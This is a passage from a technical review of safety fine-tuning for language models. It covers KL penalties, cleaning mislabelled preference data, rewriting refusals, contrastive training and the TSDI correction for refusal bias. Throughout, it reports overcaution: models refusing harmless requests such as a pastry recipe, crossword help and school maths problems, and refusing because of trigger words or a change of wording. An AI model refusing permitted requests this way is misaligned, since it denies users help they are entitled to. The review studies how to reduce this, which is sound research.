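Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered harmful compliance on HarmBench by only 4 points, and weighting those tokens lowered it by another 17.5. Changing the reference predictions produced the largest improvement, 41 points. Wang and colleagues did not test that change with a penalty on all tokens, so selecting tokens may matter less than the paper's title suggests.

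PACT is also meant only to preserve existing safety. It uses the same tokens for every harm category and pulls the fine-tuned model towards the reference model's behaviour. If the reference model answers most adult-content requests, the penalty does little to make the fine-tuned model refuse them.

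## What cleaning and rewriting the training data change

Developers can also change the training data without changing the KL penalty. The simplest change is to delete preference pairs that look mislabelled, which Tran and colleagues tried on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Finding suspect pairs

Ji and colleagues built PKU-SafeRLHF from 44,600 prompts. Language models wrote more than three-quarters of the prompts, and Alpaca models, which had been trained to follow instructions but not specifically to refuse, wrote the responses. For each prompt, a model wrote one response and then ten alternatives. A program kept the three alternatives least similar to the first response, discarded any garbled ones and paired the first response with one of those left, chosen at random. Annotators working with AI then labelled each response for harm and compared the two.

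Large sets of preference labels contain mistakes. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions and varying expertise among the causes. A safety judge is an easy way to look for these mistakes. Tran and colleagues used MD-Judge to check a smaller version of the dataset, with just over 30,000 records. In a fair number of pairs, the response labelled safer had the lower probability of being safe. They removed a pair if the other response's probability was more than 0.25 higher. The table applies this rule to four invented pairs.

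| Response labelled safer | Other response | Other minus safer | Removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.85 | No |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 | No |

Like the earlier check, the rule misses the last pair, in which both responses are almost certainly unsafe. In the real data, it removed 577 of 26,872 pairs, or about 2%.

### Safer models on the same frontier

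Tran and colleagues then repeated the safety training with the same settings. At a given KL penalty and training length, models trained on the cleaned data were much safer on adult content. But on a plot of safety against helpfulness, models trained on the cleaned and uncleaned data mostly lay on the same Pareto frontier. A developer could have reached much the same combinations of safety and helpfulness without cleaning, by choosing a different penalty or training length.

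The noticeable effect of just 577 pairs is surprising, but DPO's weighting may explain it, since a pair that the model ranks against its label keeps a large weight. Suppose the model has learned to prefer safe responses, so that z, the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, is 3 for every correctly labelled pair and −3 for every mislabelled one. The correctly labelled pairs then have weights of about 5%, and the mislabelled ones about 95%. If 2.1% of pairs are mislabelled, they supply about 31% of the total weight, all of it favouring the less safe response.

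Tran and colleagues do not explain why the frontier did not move, but a possible reason follows from the training objective. Lowering the effective KL penalty, β/λ, is equivalent to multiplying every safety margin by the same factor. If cleaning enlarges all the margins by a similar factor, it acts like a lower β/λ and moves the model along the existing frontier.

Label errors can shrink margins in this way. Suppose 10% of the pairs of some kind are mislabelled and the model can't tell which ones. The DPO loss is lowest when the model predicts a 90% preference for the safer response, which makes z equal to log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If cleaning cuts the error rate to 5%, the best z rises by about a third, to 2.9. With a penalty of 0.1, the model then moves as far from the reference model as it would have on the uncleaned data with a penalty of 0.075.

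The explanation holds only if the margins on harmless prompts grew too. In the earlier log-odds example, doubling only the weak category's margin would have fixed that category without adding needless refusals. If the 577 pairs had been mostly about adult content, cleaning might have had a similarly selective effect. Measuring how much the margin grew on each prompt would test the explanation directly.

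*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* also concludes that β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, is critical to how well DPO withstands noisy data. This fits the weighting example, because a smaller penalty lets every label, including the wrong ones, move the model further.

Cleaning may still have improved the trade-off slightly. The scores are as uncertain as those in the earlier sweep, so the plots rule out a large improvement, but not one of two or three points.

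### Cleaning and scoring with the same judge

MD-Judge both selected the pairs to remove and scored the resulting models. If it wrongly classified frank advice on sexual health as unsafe, some pairs in which annotators correctly preferred such advice would be removed from the training data. The model would then learn to avoid the advice, and MD-Judge would give it a higher safety score for doing so.

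Tran and colleagues therefore scored the models with Llama Guard 3 as well, which was not used in the cleaning, and found the same improvement on adult content. This is some evidence that the improvement is real, because the two judges disagree about many adult-content answers, as they did for SACPO. The check can't detect mistakes that both judges make, and someone would have to read a sample of the 577 pairs to find those.

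Using several judges makes the cleaning less dependent on one model's mistakes. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored each model's answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows some of the results for PKU-SafeRLHF, where a higher reward is better.

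| How suspect pairs were found | Average reward after removing them | Average reward after flipping their labels |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Majority of six reward models | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| All six reward models | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Flipping a label helps only when the annotator chose the wrong response. If both responses are harmful, the flipped pair still teaches the model to give a harmful answer. A single judge also handles such pairs badly, because it has to choose one response and will agree with the label about half the time. Yeh and Li found that a committee tends to split its votes on these pairs, so a majority rule removes more of them.

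The result for unanimous votes is odd. A majority also rejects any pair that all six models reject, so the unanimous rule removes only some of the pairs that the majority rule removes. It should have had a milder effect, yet its average reward was far below that of no cleaning. Training runs may vary so much by chance that single results in the table are unreliable. Yeh and Li also gave each answer one overall reward, so their comparison can't show whether any method improved the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

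### Reducing the influence of bad labels during training

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every pair but limits the damage from bad ones. It uses z itself to identify unreliable pairs, so it needs no safety judge and avoids the circularity. After a warm-up period, and only for a limited number of pairs, it weakens the part of a pair's update that conflicts with the direction in which the model has been learning. It also caps the influence of the pairs with the highest losses.

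Liu, Yang and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF with four models. It was more robust than standard DPO and several variants, and its advantage was largest when they deliberately flipped some labels. This tests resistance to bad labels, and the method could have the same limitation as cleaning. If better labels strengthen safety training on all prompts alike, the model will become both safer and less helpful.

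The method could also make a category gap worse. A pair can conflict with what the model has learned because its label is wrong, or because the model hasn't yet learned that kind of harm. In a weak category, many correctly labelled pairs may look like errors. The warm-up period and the limit on the number of pairs reduce this risk. Comparing the share of weakened updates in each harm category would show whether it remains.

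### Taking the refusal out of the answer

Deleting pairs or reducing their influence can't add examples that a dataset lacks. Ji and colleagues define sexual content mainly as illegal pornography and sexual acts without consent, and put legal sexual material at the lowest of three severity levels. The SALAD-Bench question about bondage concerns consenting adults. If the version of Ji and colleagues' dataset that Tran and colleagues used has a similar emphasis, it may contain few examples of declining such questions, even if its labels are clean.

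Developers can instead rewrite the answers. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided refusals into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a reason, such as that counterfeiting is illegal. They took 256 harmful prompts with safe answers and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each answer in several ways. They then fine-tuned four base models on each version of the answers, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. The prompts stayed the same, so differences between models fine-tuned from the same base come from the form of the answers.

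The table shows results for two of the models. The harmless prompts are the safe ones from XSTest, and the harmful prompts come from the MaliciousInstruct test.

| Safety answers in training | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful compliance (%) | Mistral 7B: harmless answered (%) | Mistral 7B: harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
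| Statement only | 48 | 2 | 56 | 1 |
| Reason only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66 | 2 | 69 | 3 |
| Reason only, naming the request | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

Removing the refusal statement raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered from 39% to 71%, while harmful compliance rose by only 4 points. The version with reasons in general terms kept harmful compliance at 2%, the same as with the full refusals, and raised the share of harmless prompts answered by 27 points. On AdvBench, a second set of harmful prompts, harmful compliance stayed between 1% and 6% for every version and both models.

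On four harder tests, which include prompts written to get around safety training, harmful compliance averaged 20% with reasons only and 21% with full refusals for Llama, and 15% and 16% for Mistral. General ability hardly changed. Llama 3.3 70B both rewrote the training answers and judged the results, which is a possible source of bias. Its verdicts on harmless prompts agreed well with human ones, and a check with GPT-5.1 showed the same trend for safety.

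Why would a polite opening sentence cause so many needless refusals? Kim and Kim suggest that the model learns to connect a fixed phrase with risky words in the prompt, and ran three experiments on Llama that support this:

- They began every safety answer with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal. The model still answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so even a neutral phrase can do the damage if it always accompanies harmful prompts.
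- They replaced the single refusal statement with 15 differently worded ones, and the share rose from 39% to 55%.
- They added the statement only to answers about prompts containing one chosen word. With "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing that word, compared with 88% when no answer had a statement. The share didn't change for harmless prompts with "drug" or "steal", though it fell from 60% to 42% for those with "money".

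The effect was smaller for some words. When the chosen word was "kill", the model answered 76% of the harmless prompts containing it, instead of 82%, a difference of three prompts out of 50.

Deleting answers differs from rewriting them. When Tran and colleagues removed nearly 2,000 examples whose responses opened with refusal words, a general bias towards refusing remained. They also used preference pairs, while Kim and Kim trained base models by imitation, so a developer using DPO can't assume that rewriting would help as much.

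### Separating harmful prompts from harmless lookalikes

A model may also need to learn to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones before it learns to refuse. Training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others, roughly in proportion to how similar the prompts' gradients are. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this similarity is high between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, such as a question about eliminating jobs at a company. Ordinary safety fine-tuning hardly changes the similarity, so refusals spread from harmful prompts to the lookalikes.

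The DCR method adds a training stage before safety fine-tuning. This stage uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. It trains the model to give prompts in the same group similar activations and prompts in different groups dissimilar ones. This contrastive training acts on a middle layer and leaves the later layers unchanged. The model then goes through ordinary fine-tuning on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers.

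Lu and colleagues compared DCR with the same fine-tuning alone and with fine-tuning that had the XSTest lookalikes added to its data. The lookalike column in the table averages four tests other than XSTest, because XSTest prompts were used in training. The safety score comes from a Llama Guard model. The helpfulness win rate compares each model's answers to ordinary prompts with the standard model's, so 50% means equally good.

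| Model | Training | Harmless lookalikes answered (%) | Safety score (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Standard | 77.5 | 72 | 50.0 |
| | Lookalikes added | 77.5 | 77 | 50.1 |
| | DCR | 88.3 | 81 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 72.0 | 95 | 50.0 |
| | Lookalikes added | 77.5 | 95 | 49.9 |
| | DCR | 88.0 | 94 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 81.8 | 93 | 50.0 |
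| | Lookalikes added | 81.8 | 91 | 49.7 |
| | DCR | 91.5 | 91 | 46.0 |

The same 250 lookalikes helped much more in the contrastive stage than as extra fine-tuning examples. DCR improved all three measures for the smallest model. For the two larger models, the share of lookalikes answered rose by 10 to 16 points and safety fell by only one or two points, but answers to ordinary prompts got worse. Llama 3 8B also lost some general ability, including 6 points on a science test.

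Lu and colleagues also tested two methods, Surgical and SCANS, that adjust a model's activations while it generates text. On Qwen2.5 7B, Surgical matched DCR on lookalikes and came within a point of it on safety, but its win rate was only 35.7%. On Llama 3 8B, DCR did better than SCANS on all three measures. SCANS answered 88.3% of lookalikes, scored 88% on safety and had a win rate of 45.5%.

In terms of the log-odds example, DCR is meant to shrink the margin on harmless prompts while keeping the margins on harmful ones. That changes the ratio between them, which a smaller KL penalty can't do. It might also narrow category gaps, because it treats all harmful prompts as one group and draws them closer together. A refusal learned on fraud might then carry over more easily to adult content. Lu and colleagues report only an average over five safety tests, so any effect on category gaps is a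 guess.

### Which changes moved the frontier

Only Tran and colleagues trained models at many settings with and without their change to the data, and they found no clear shift. Deleting mislabelled pairs is still worthwhile because it takes little work and stops the model from learning from wrong examples. But a developer who has already tuned the KL penalty shouldn't expect deleting them to allow more helpfulness.

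Removing refusal statements probably improved the trade-off between harmful compliance and over-refusal. Kim and Kim compared single models rather than whole trade-off curves, so a smaller amount of ordinary safety training might have produced some of the same gain. But that is unlikely to explain the 27-point rise in harmless answers with almost no change in harmful compliance. They did not measure a helpfulness win rate, so the effect on the quality of ordinary answers is unknown.

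Whether DCR improves the balance between safety and helpfulness depends on how helpfulness is measured. Lu and colleagues plotted a curve for the 1.5-billion-parameter model by testing it at intervals during fine-tuning. With standard training, the model answered fewer lookalikes as it became safer, while with DCR it kept answering nearly all of them. But those lookalikes were the XSTest prompts from the contrastive stage, so the results on the other four tests are better evidence that DCR improves the balance between safety and over-refusal. On the two larger models, DCR did not improve the balance between safety and general helpfulness, because win rates were lower.

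## A general tilt towards refusing and its correction

Neither a smaller KL penalty nor cleaner data clearly improved the trade-off, so Tran and colleagues looked at how a model becomes less helpful under strong safety training. Their models had begun to refuse clearly harmless requests. The model with β/λ = 0.025 and 200 iterations answered a request for an Israeli cheese pastry recipe by apologizing that it was not a professional chef, and a request for crossword help by replying that a language model could not solve clues.

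Many of these answers began with the same few phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "Unfortunately". Tran and colleagues suspected a refusal bias, an increased tendency to start with words of refusal regardless of the prompt.

### The random-prompt test

To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Safety training changes the scores, and part of the change depends on the prompt. Tran and colleagues used prompts that contain no request to isolate the part that doesn't depend on the prompt.

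They took words from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and strung random ones together into 500 prompts of 10 to 40 tokens. Each prompt came with 19 random tokens in place of an answer, which let them read the scores at the first 20 answer positions. They ran every pair through the model before and after safety training and calculated, for each position i,

b_i = average over the 500 pairs of (scores after safety training − scores before).

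The result, b_i, contains one number for each vocabulary token. The tokens for "no", "none", "cannot", "unfortunately" and "sorry" rose much more than the average token. The rise was larger at smaller values of β/λ and varied by position.

The safety data contain no information about how to answer meaningless prompts, so ideally training would not change those answers. But an apology is a reasonable reply to gibberish, and a more cautious model might apologize more often. Random prompts can also contain risky words, such as "robber" in the sample prompt that Tran and colleagues print, and a single word like that can raise the chance of a refusal. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from particular words. Repeating the test with a word list that excludes risky terms would show how much.

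Other models show a more extreme tilt towards refusing. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took a version of Llama 3 8B whose original safety training had been removed and fine-tuned it on harmful prompts with refusals, plus about 22,000 ordinary instructions with normal answers. In one test, the model refused none of the school mathematics problems before this training and 96% of them afterwards.

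### Deleting the refusals

Tran and colleagues tested whether the bias came from refusal phrases in the training data. They deleted nearly 2,000 examples whose responses began with a phrase from their list of refusal keywords, then repeated the safety training. A similar bias appeared, and they concluded that it is inherent to safety training.

That conclusion may be too strong. They plotted the bias after 200 iterations for the full data but after 300 for the reduced data, so the longer training could have hidden a moderate improvement. The deletion also missed refusals that opened with words not on the list.

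Kim and Kim found that Llama 3.1 8B answered more harmless XSTest prompts when the refusal statement came later in each safety answer in the training data. It answered 39% with the statement at the start, 58% with it in the middle and 60% with it at the end.

The two results may be compatible because DPO, unlike Kim and Kim's imitation training, also makes unsafe answers less likely. Those answers often begin by complying directly, and when such openings become less likely, others must become more likely. These could include "No" or "Sorry", even if no response in the data starts that way. Nobody has tested this explanation, but a good first step would be to measure the bias after imitation training on the same reduced data.

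### Subtracting the average shift

Tran and colleagues' correction is called Token-level Safety-Debiased Inference, or TSDI. It needs no further training and works as follows:

1. Build the 500 random pairs.
2. Run them through the models from before and after safety training, and compute b_i for each of the first 20 positions.
3. When the safety-trained model answers a real prompt, subtract b_1 from its scores before it picks the first token, b_2 before the second, and so on up to b_20.
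4. From the twenty-first token onwards, generate text as usual.

Bach and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the early positions, so it makes sense to correct only the opening. The opening can also determine the rest of the answer. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the base version of Olmo 3 7B goes on to refuse both safe and unsafe requests when its answer opens with an apology.

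In a made-up example, a model's vocabulary consists of three words, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here". When a user asks for a recipe, the model's scores for the first word of its reply are 0, 2 and 2 before safety training, which gives "Sorry" a probability of 6%. Safety training raises the score for "Sorry" to 3.5 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the probability of "Sorry" rises to 69%. On random prompts, safety training raises the score for "Sorry" by 3 on average and doesn't change the average scores for the other words. Subtracting these average shifts from the recipe scores leaves 0.5, 2 and 2, which lowers the probability of "Sorry" to 10%.

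The same subtraction applies to harmful prompts. The table is based on the assumptions that they have the same starting scores and that safety training shifts only the score of "Sorry".

| Prompt | Shift from safety training | "Sorry" before training | "Sorry" after training | "Sorry" after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 3.5 | 6% | 69% | 10% |
| Weak harm category | 5 | 6% | 91% | 33% |
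| Well-covered harm category | 8 | 6% | 99.5% | 91% |

A strong, specific reaction to a harmful prompt survives the correction, but most refusals in weak categories disappear. The correction can therefore widen the gap between categories unless the developer also strengthens the safety training.

### Proposition 1

Tran and colleagues describe the correction in terms of learned safety, which they also define for unfinished responses:

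g_θ(x, y) = (β/λ) · log( π_θ(y | x) / π_r(y | x) ),

where π_θ is the safety-trained model and π_r is the helpfulness-trained model it started from. Let G_i(y_i) be the average learned safety when token y_i comes at position i, taken over random prompts and random earlier tokens. Write p′ for the corrected model's probability of the next token and p_r for that of π_r. Proposition 1 states that, for each of the first 20 positions,

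p′(y_i | x, y_1…y_{i−1}) / p_r(y_i | x, y_1…y_{i−1}) ∝ exp( [ g_θ(x, y_1…y_i) − G_i(y_i) ] / (β/λ) ).

The corrected model differs from the helpfulness-trained one only by as much as a token's learned safety on the current prompt differs from that token's average learned safety on meaningless prompts.

The proof uses the fact that a token's raw score is the logarithm of its probability plus a number shared by all tokens. The change in score from safety training is therefore the learned safety divided by β/λ, plus another shared number. The vector b_i is the average of this change over random prompts. Once b_i is subtracted, the shared numbers cancel when softmax makes the probabilities add up to one.

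In the recipe example with β/λ = 0.025, the shift of 3.5 for "Sorry" corresponds to a learned safety of 0.0875, and the average shift of 3 corresponds to 0.075. Dividing the difference, 0.0125, by 0.025 gives 0.5, the score "Sorry" kept.

The proposition describes what the subtraction does but does not show that the result is better. That conclusion depends on the assumption that learned safety should average zero on prompts unrelated to the training data. Tran and colleagues warn that if the random prompts overlapped substantially with the safety data, the subtraction would remove safety that the developer wanted.

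The proposition does help explain how TSDI could move the frontier when a change in the KL penalty can't. In the earlier log-odds example, the safety margins were 0.1 in the weak harm category and 0.05 on harmless prompts, a ratio of two that no KL penalty can change. Suppose 0.04 of each margin is general tilt. Subtracting it leaves 0.06 and 0.01, a ratio of six. If the developer then lowered β/λ to 0.015, the model would refuse 95% of prompts in the weak category and about 3% of harmless prompts. Without the correction, reaching 95% meant refusing 12% of harmless prompts.

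### Results

Tran and colleagues applied TSDI to the models from their sweep of KL penalties and training lengths. The compliance rate on harmless prompts rose at every setting without a loss of safety. For the model trained with β/λ = 0.025 for 200 iterations, the helpfulness win rate rose from 59% to 67%.

The corrected model gave a recipe for the cheese pastries. When asked why cats rub against people's legs, the uncorrected model began "No, I do not know" and then listed several likely reasons, while the corrected model gave only the reasons. The answers to harmful prompts hardly changed, and both versions declined the question about sexual bondage in identical words.

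The win rate improved less than the compliance rate, especially for the least helpful models. The response to the crossword request shows why. The corrected model opened with a cheerful sentence about how good crosswords are for the brain, then wrote "Unfortunately, I can't provide any assistance with solving a specific crossword puzzle." The first sentence has 15 words, probably a little over 20 tokens, so the refusal seems to begin just after the correction ends. Correcting more positions might only postpone the refusal. Tran and colleagues got similar trade-off curves when they corrected only the first 5 or 10 tokens, and when they drew the random words from Bing search questions.

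They measured how far the frontier moved by calculating its hypervolume. On a plot of safety against helpfulness, with both measures rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each model covers the rectangle between its point and a reference point near the worst corner. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. For example, with the reference point at (0, 0), models at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) cover an area of 0.75, and adding a model at (0.9, 0.9) increases that to 0.91.

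| Category | MD-Judge, no correction | MD-Judge, TSDI | Llama Guard 3, no correction | Llama Guard 3, TSDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.846 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Trade and compliance | 0.834 | 1.007 | 0.963 | 1.084 |
| Security threats | 0.929 | 1.046 | 0.926 | 1.038 |

TSDI increased the area in all three categories under both judges, though the increase was smallest for adult content. Some areas exceed 1, which is possible if the reference point lies slightly below zero on both axes. The paper gives the reference point as 11/12 on each axis, probably by mistake, since that would limit the area to 1/144.

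Tran and colleagues call the improvement statistically reliable because it varied little over three random seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.01 or less. But they applied each seed to the same trained models, so these deviations measure only the randomness in the correction and not how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

They also compared TSDI with two existing methods that act while a model is in use:

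- **Self-reminder** surrounds the user's prompt with instructions to answer responsibly. It made the models safer, but without moving the frontier.
- **SafeDecoding** combines the scores of a base model and a safety-trained model for the first few tokens. With the helpfulness-trained model as the base, it preserved helpfulness but left the safety score for adult content very low.

TSDI had the better trade-off curve in both comparisons. However, the other two methods were designed for resisting adversarial prompts, not for this task, and Tran and colleagues ran SafeDecoding with its original settings instead of retuning it.

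### Is the corrected model safe in every category?

Tran and colleagues conclude that TSDI achieves "high safety levels across all safety categories while preserving helpfulness". Their scores support this for 15 of the 16 SALAD-Bench categories. In each of those, MD-Judge rated at least 96.7% of the corrected model's answers safe (with β/λ = 0.025). On adult content it rated 76.5% safe and 48 of the 204 answers unsafe. The category gap is 20 points, smaller than SACPO's 36 but still large. With Llama Guard 3, a more lenient judge, the adult content score is 90.7% and the gap is 7 points.

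The corrected model's helpfulness win rate was 67.1%, against 68.2% for SACPO. If both figures come from all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, chance could easily explain the difference, so the two are best treated as equally helpful. But the corrected model is safer than SACPO in all 16 categories under MD-Judge and in 14 under Llama Guard 3.

The corrected model compares more favourably with beaver v2. Under MD-Judge, it is about as safe as beaver v2 on adult content, and its win rate is 27 points higher.

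Subtracting a preference for refusing words shouldn't make a model safer, so the safety gain over SACPO probably comes from the stronger safety training, with TSDI restoring the helpfulness lost in that training. Full category scores for the same model without TSDI would show how much of the gain, if any, comes from the correction. They would also show whether the correction reduced safety more for adult content than for other categories, as in the three-word example.

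### Refusals that depend on single words

TSDI makes the same change for every prompt, while many needless refusals depend on particular words. In each prompt of their 2025 over-refusal test, Yuan and colleagues labelled the words likely to cause a refusal. They checked whether standard explanation methods, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, could find those words automatically. SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to the output, did best, matching the labels with 82% accuracy.

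Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much individual words affect refusals in eight recent models, including several from the Qwen3.5 family. They took harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that was not influential changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points.

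When Zhang and colleagues appended one unrelated harm word to prompts that all eight models had been answering, refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. Those prompts came from a harmful set, but the effect also appeared on 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Adding strong trigger words to these, mostly sexual terms and slurs, raised refusals by 37 points more than adding neutral words did. In nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so some may have been sensible responses to what looked like a different question.

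Training can create such associations. Kim and Kim examined which words in harmless XSTest prompts most influenced Llama's first token. In a model trained on answers that included refusal statements, the most influential words were risky ones in 61% of cases and uninformative ones in another 30%. In a model trained on reasons alone, they were words that carried the meaning of the request in 99% of cases.

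Xue and colleagues traced some triggers back to individual training prompts. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each prompt. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for legal ways to access the cabinet. They then rewrote the harmless versions in three steps, each further from the original wording. The table shows how often the Llama 3 model refused them for each of two weights on refusals in the training loss.

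| Harmless prompt | Before safety training (%) | Trained on refusals only (%) | 20% weight on refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original remnant | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Slightly reworded | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| Reworded further | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Only the general idea kept | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

When trained only on refusals, the model refused nearly everything and the wording of the prompt hardly mattered, as expected from a general tilt towards refusing. When ordinary instructions made up most of the loss, the refusal rate depended much more on how close a prompt was to the harmful original. The same model can therefore have both a general tilt and a sensitivity to how closely a prompt resembles a harmful one, in proportions that depend on the training.

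A general tilt towards refusing and refusals that depend on the prompt may also need different remedies. To retrain a model against over-refusal, Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the remnants. The model's refusal rate on mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%, but it still refused 59% of the hard subset of OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The retraining largely removed the general tilt but left most of the refusals that depended on the prompt.

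### Refusals that change under paraphrase

Models often treat two phrasings of the same request differently, which a purely general tilt would not produce. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) describes requests for local businesses and services in several wordings. Asking for a list never led to a refusal in any of the five sectors studied, but asking for doctors or nursing homes in terms of advice or trust led to refusals 64% to 84% of the time.

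Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied this inconsistency on a larger scale. They rewrote 2,000 prompts from over-refusal tests up to five times each, keeping the intent the same, to produce about 10,000 prompts. For every prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had answered. They scored each refused prompt by how differently the model processed it and those five, based on the tokens, their probabilities and how surprising the text was. The "confusion rate" is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75.

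Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one is far less consistent. The models differ less than those rates suggest, because their average scores were 0.737 and 0.670, and the cutoff of 0.75 is just above the higher one. The score also doesn't directly measure the share of requests that a model answers in one wording and refuses in another, which would be more informative for users.

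*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when the prompt stated that the user worked in the legal system. The stated role itself, rather than a particular word or phrase, seems to have caused the refusals. Rewording the statement made little difference for Llama, which refused 11 or 12 of 200 requests from a supposed lawyer, depending on the wording.

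### What a fixed correction can't repair

Because TSDI subtracts the same amount for every prompt, it can't make a model more consistent. Suppose three phrasings of a harmless question have log-odds of refusal of −3, 1 and 5, or refusal rates of 5%, 73% and 99%. Lowering all three by 3 gives −6, −2 and 2, or 0.2%, 12% and 88%. The model now answers the second phrasing most of the time but still usually refuses the third, and the differences in log-odds are unchanged. A larger subtraction would fix the third phrasing but also remove more refusals of harmful requests.

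The scores of refusing words affect safety. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) preserves a model's refusals by holding the scores of safety-related tokens steady while a developer fine-tunes the model for a new task. A correction that instead lowers these scores too far would presumably weaken the model's refusals.

Corrections aimed at particular prompts also have drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues identified the likely trigger words and then tried three corrections: telling the model to ignore the words, having a language model rephrase the prompt, and reducing the model's attention to the words. The table shows the share of prompts that two of the four models each answered.

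| Model and prompts | No correction (%) | Ignore the words (%) | Rephrase (%) | Reduce attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, safe | 86.8 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 96.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, unsafe | 28.5 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safe | 91.6 | 93.0 | 98.7 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe | 68.5 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

Every method made the models answer more unsafe prompts as well as more safe ones. Rephrasing gave both models the best balance between answering safe prompts and refusing unsafe ones. Reducing attention to the trigger words lowered Llama 2's safety far more, perhaps because those words often make an unsafe prompt recognizable.

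TSDI also cannot add a refusal that the safety training failed to teach. If a model readily answers an explicit request in the adult-content category, lowering the scores of refusing words can't help. *RISA* (2026) describes a method that works in both directions. It inspects the prompt and the model's first answer, using fixed rules for clear cases and a small classifier for the rest. It substitutes a refusal for any answer it classifies as wrongly compliant, has the model try again after any refusal it classifies as wrong, and leaves other answers alone. This improved safety in three models while preserving their general usefulness, but a model would stay weak in any harm category that the rules and the classifier both handle badly.

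## Setting a separate safety target for each harm category

A KL penalty and TSDI's subtraction both apply to every prompt in the same way, so neither lets a developer strengthen safety in one harm category alone. Setting a separate safety target for each category would allow this. Mathematically, this is a small extension of the single-constraint objective behind Safe RLHF.

### One constraint and one multiplier per category

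Number the harm categories from 1 to K. Let g_k(x, y) equal the safety score g(x, y) when prompt x belongs to category k, and zero otherwise. The problem becomes

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to: average of g_k(x, y) ≥ 0 for every category k.

The model in the earlier three-category example met a safety requirement averaged across categories, despite an average safety of −6 on adult content. It fails when each category has its own requirement, no matter how much it improves on fraud.

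Each requirement has its own multiplier, λ_k. In an appendix to the SACPO paper, Wachi and colleagues worked out the best model for any number of safety functions:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) · exp(λ_1 · g_1(x, y) / β) · … · exp(λ_K · g_K(x, y) / β).

For a prompt in category k, every safety factor equals 1 except the one containing λ_k. In another earlier example, λ had to be above 0.25 to make refusals more likely on fraud and above 2.5 to make them more likely on adult content. A single multiplier would have to exceed 2.5 for both categories, while separate multipliers could be just above 0.25 for fraud and just above 2.5 for adult content. Wachi and colleagues also allow a different threshold for each requirement, so a developer could demand more safety on weapons than on adult content.

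The factors multiply, so in theory a developer can run DPO once for helpfulness and then once for each category, with strength β/λ_k. Wachi and colleagues tested only one safety stage. With 16 stages, the later ones could undo some of the earlier training.

### How the multipliers adjust

After each round of training, the rule for updating a multiplier is

new λ_k = max(0, λ_k − η · average of g_k),

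where η is a small step size. Suppose both multipliers start at 1 and η is 0.1. If the model averages +4 on fraud and −6 on adult content, the multiplier for fraud falls to 0.6 and the one for adult content rises to 1.6. If the next round gives +2 and −2, they move to 0.4 and 1.8.

Once adult content averages exactly zero, its multiplier stops changing. The multiplier falls only if the category exceeds its target, so the pressure that made the model safe doesn't disappear as soon as training succeeds. The multiplier's final value is roughly how much the developer would gain on the main objective by lowering that category's target by one point.

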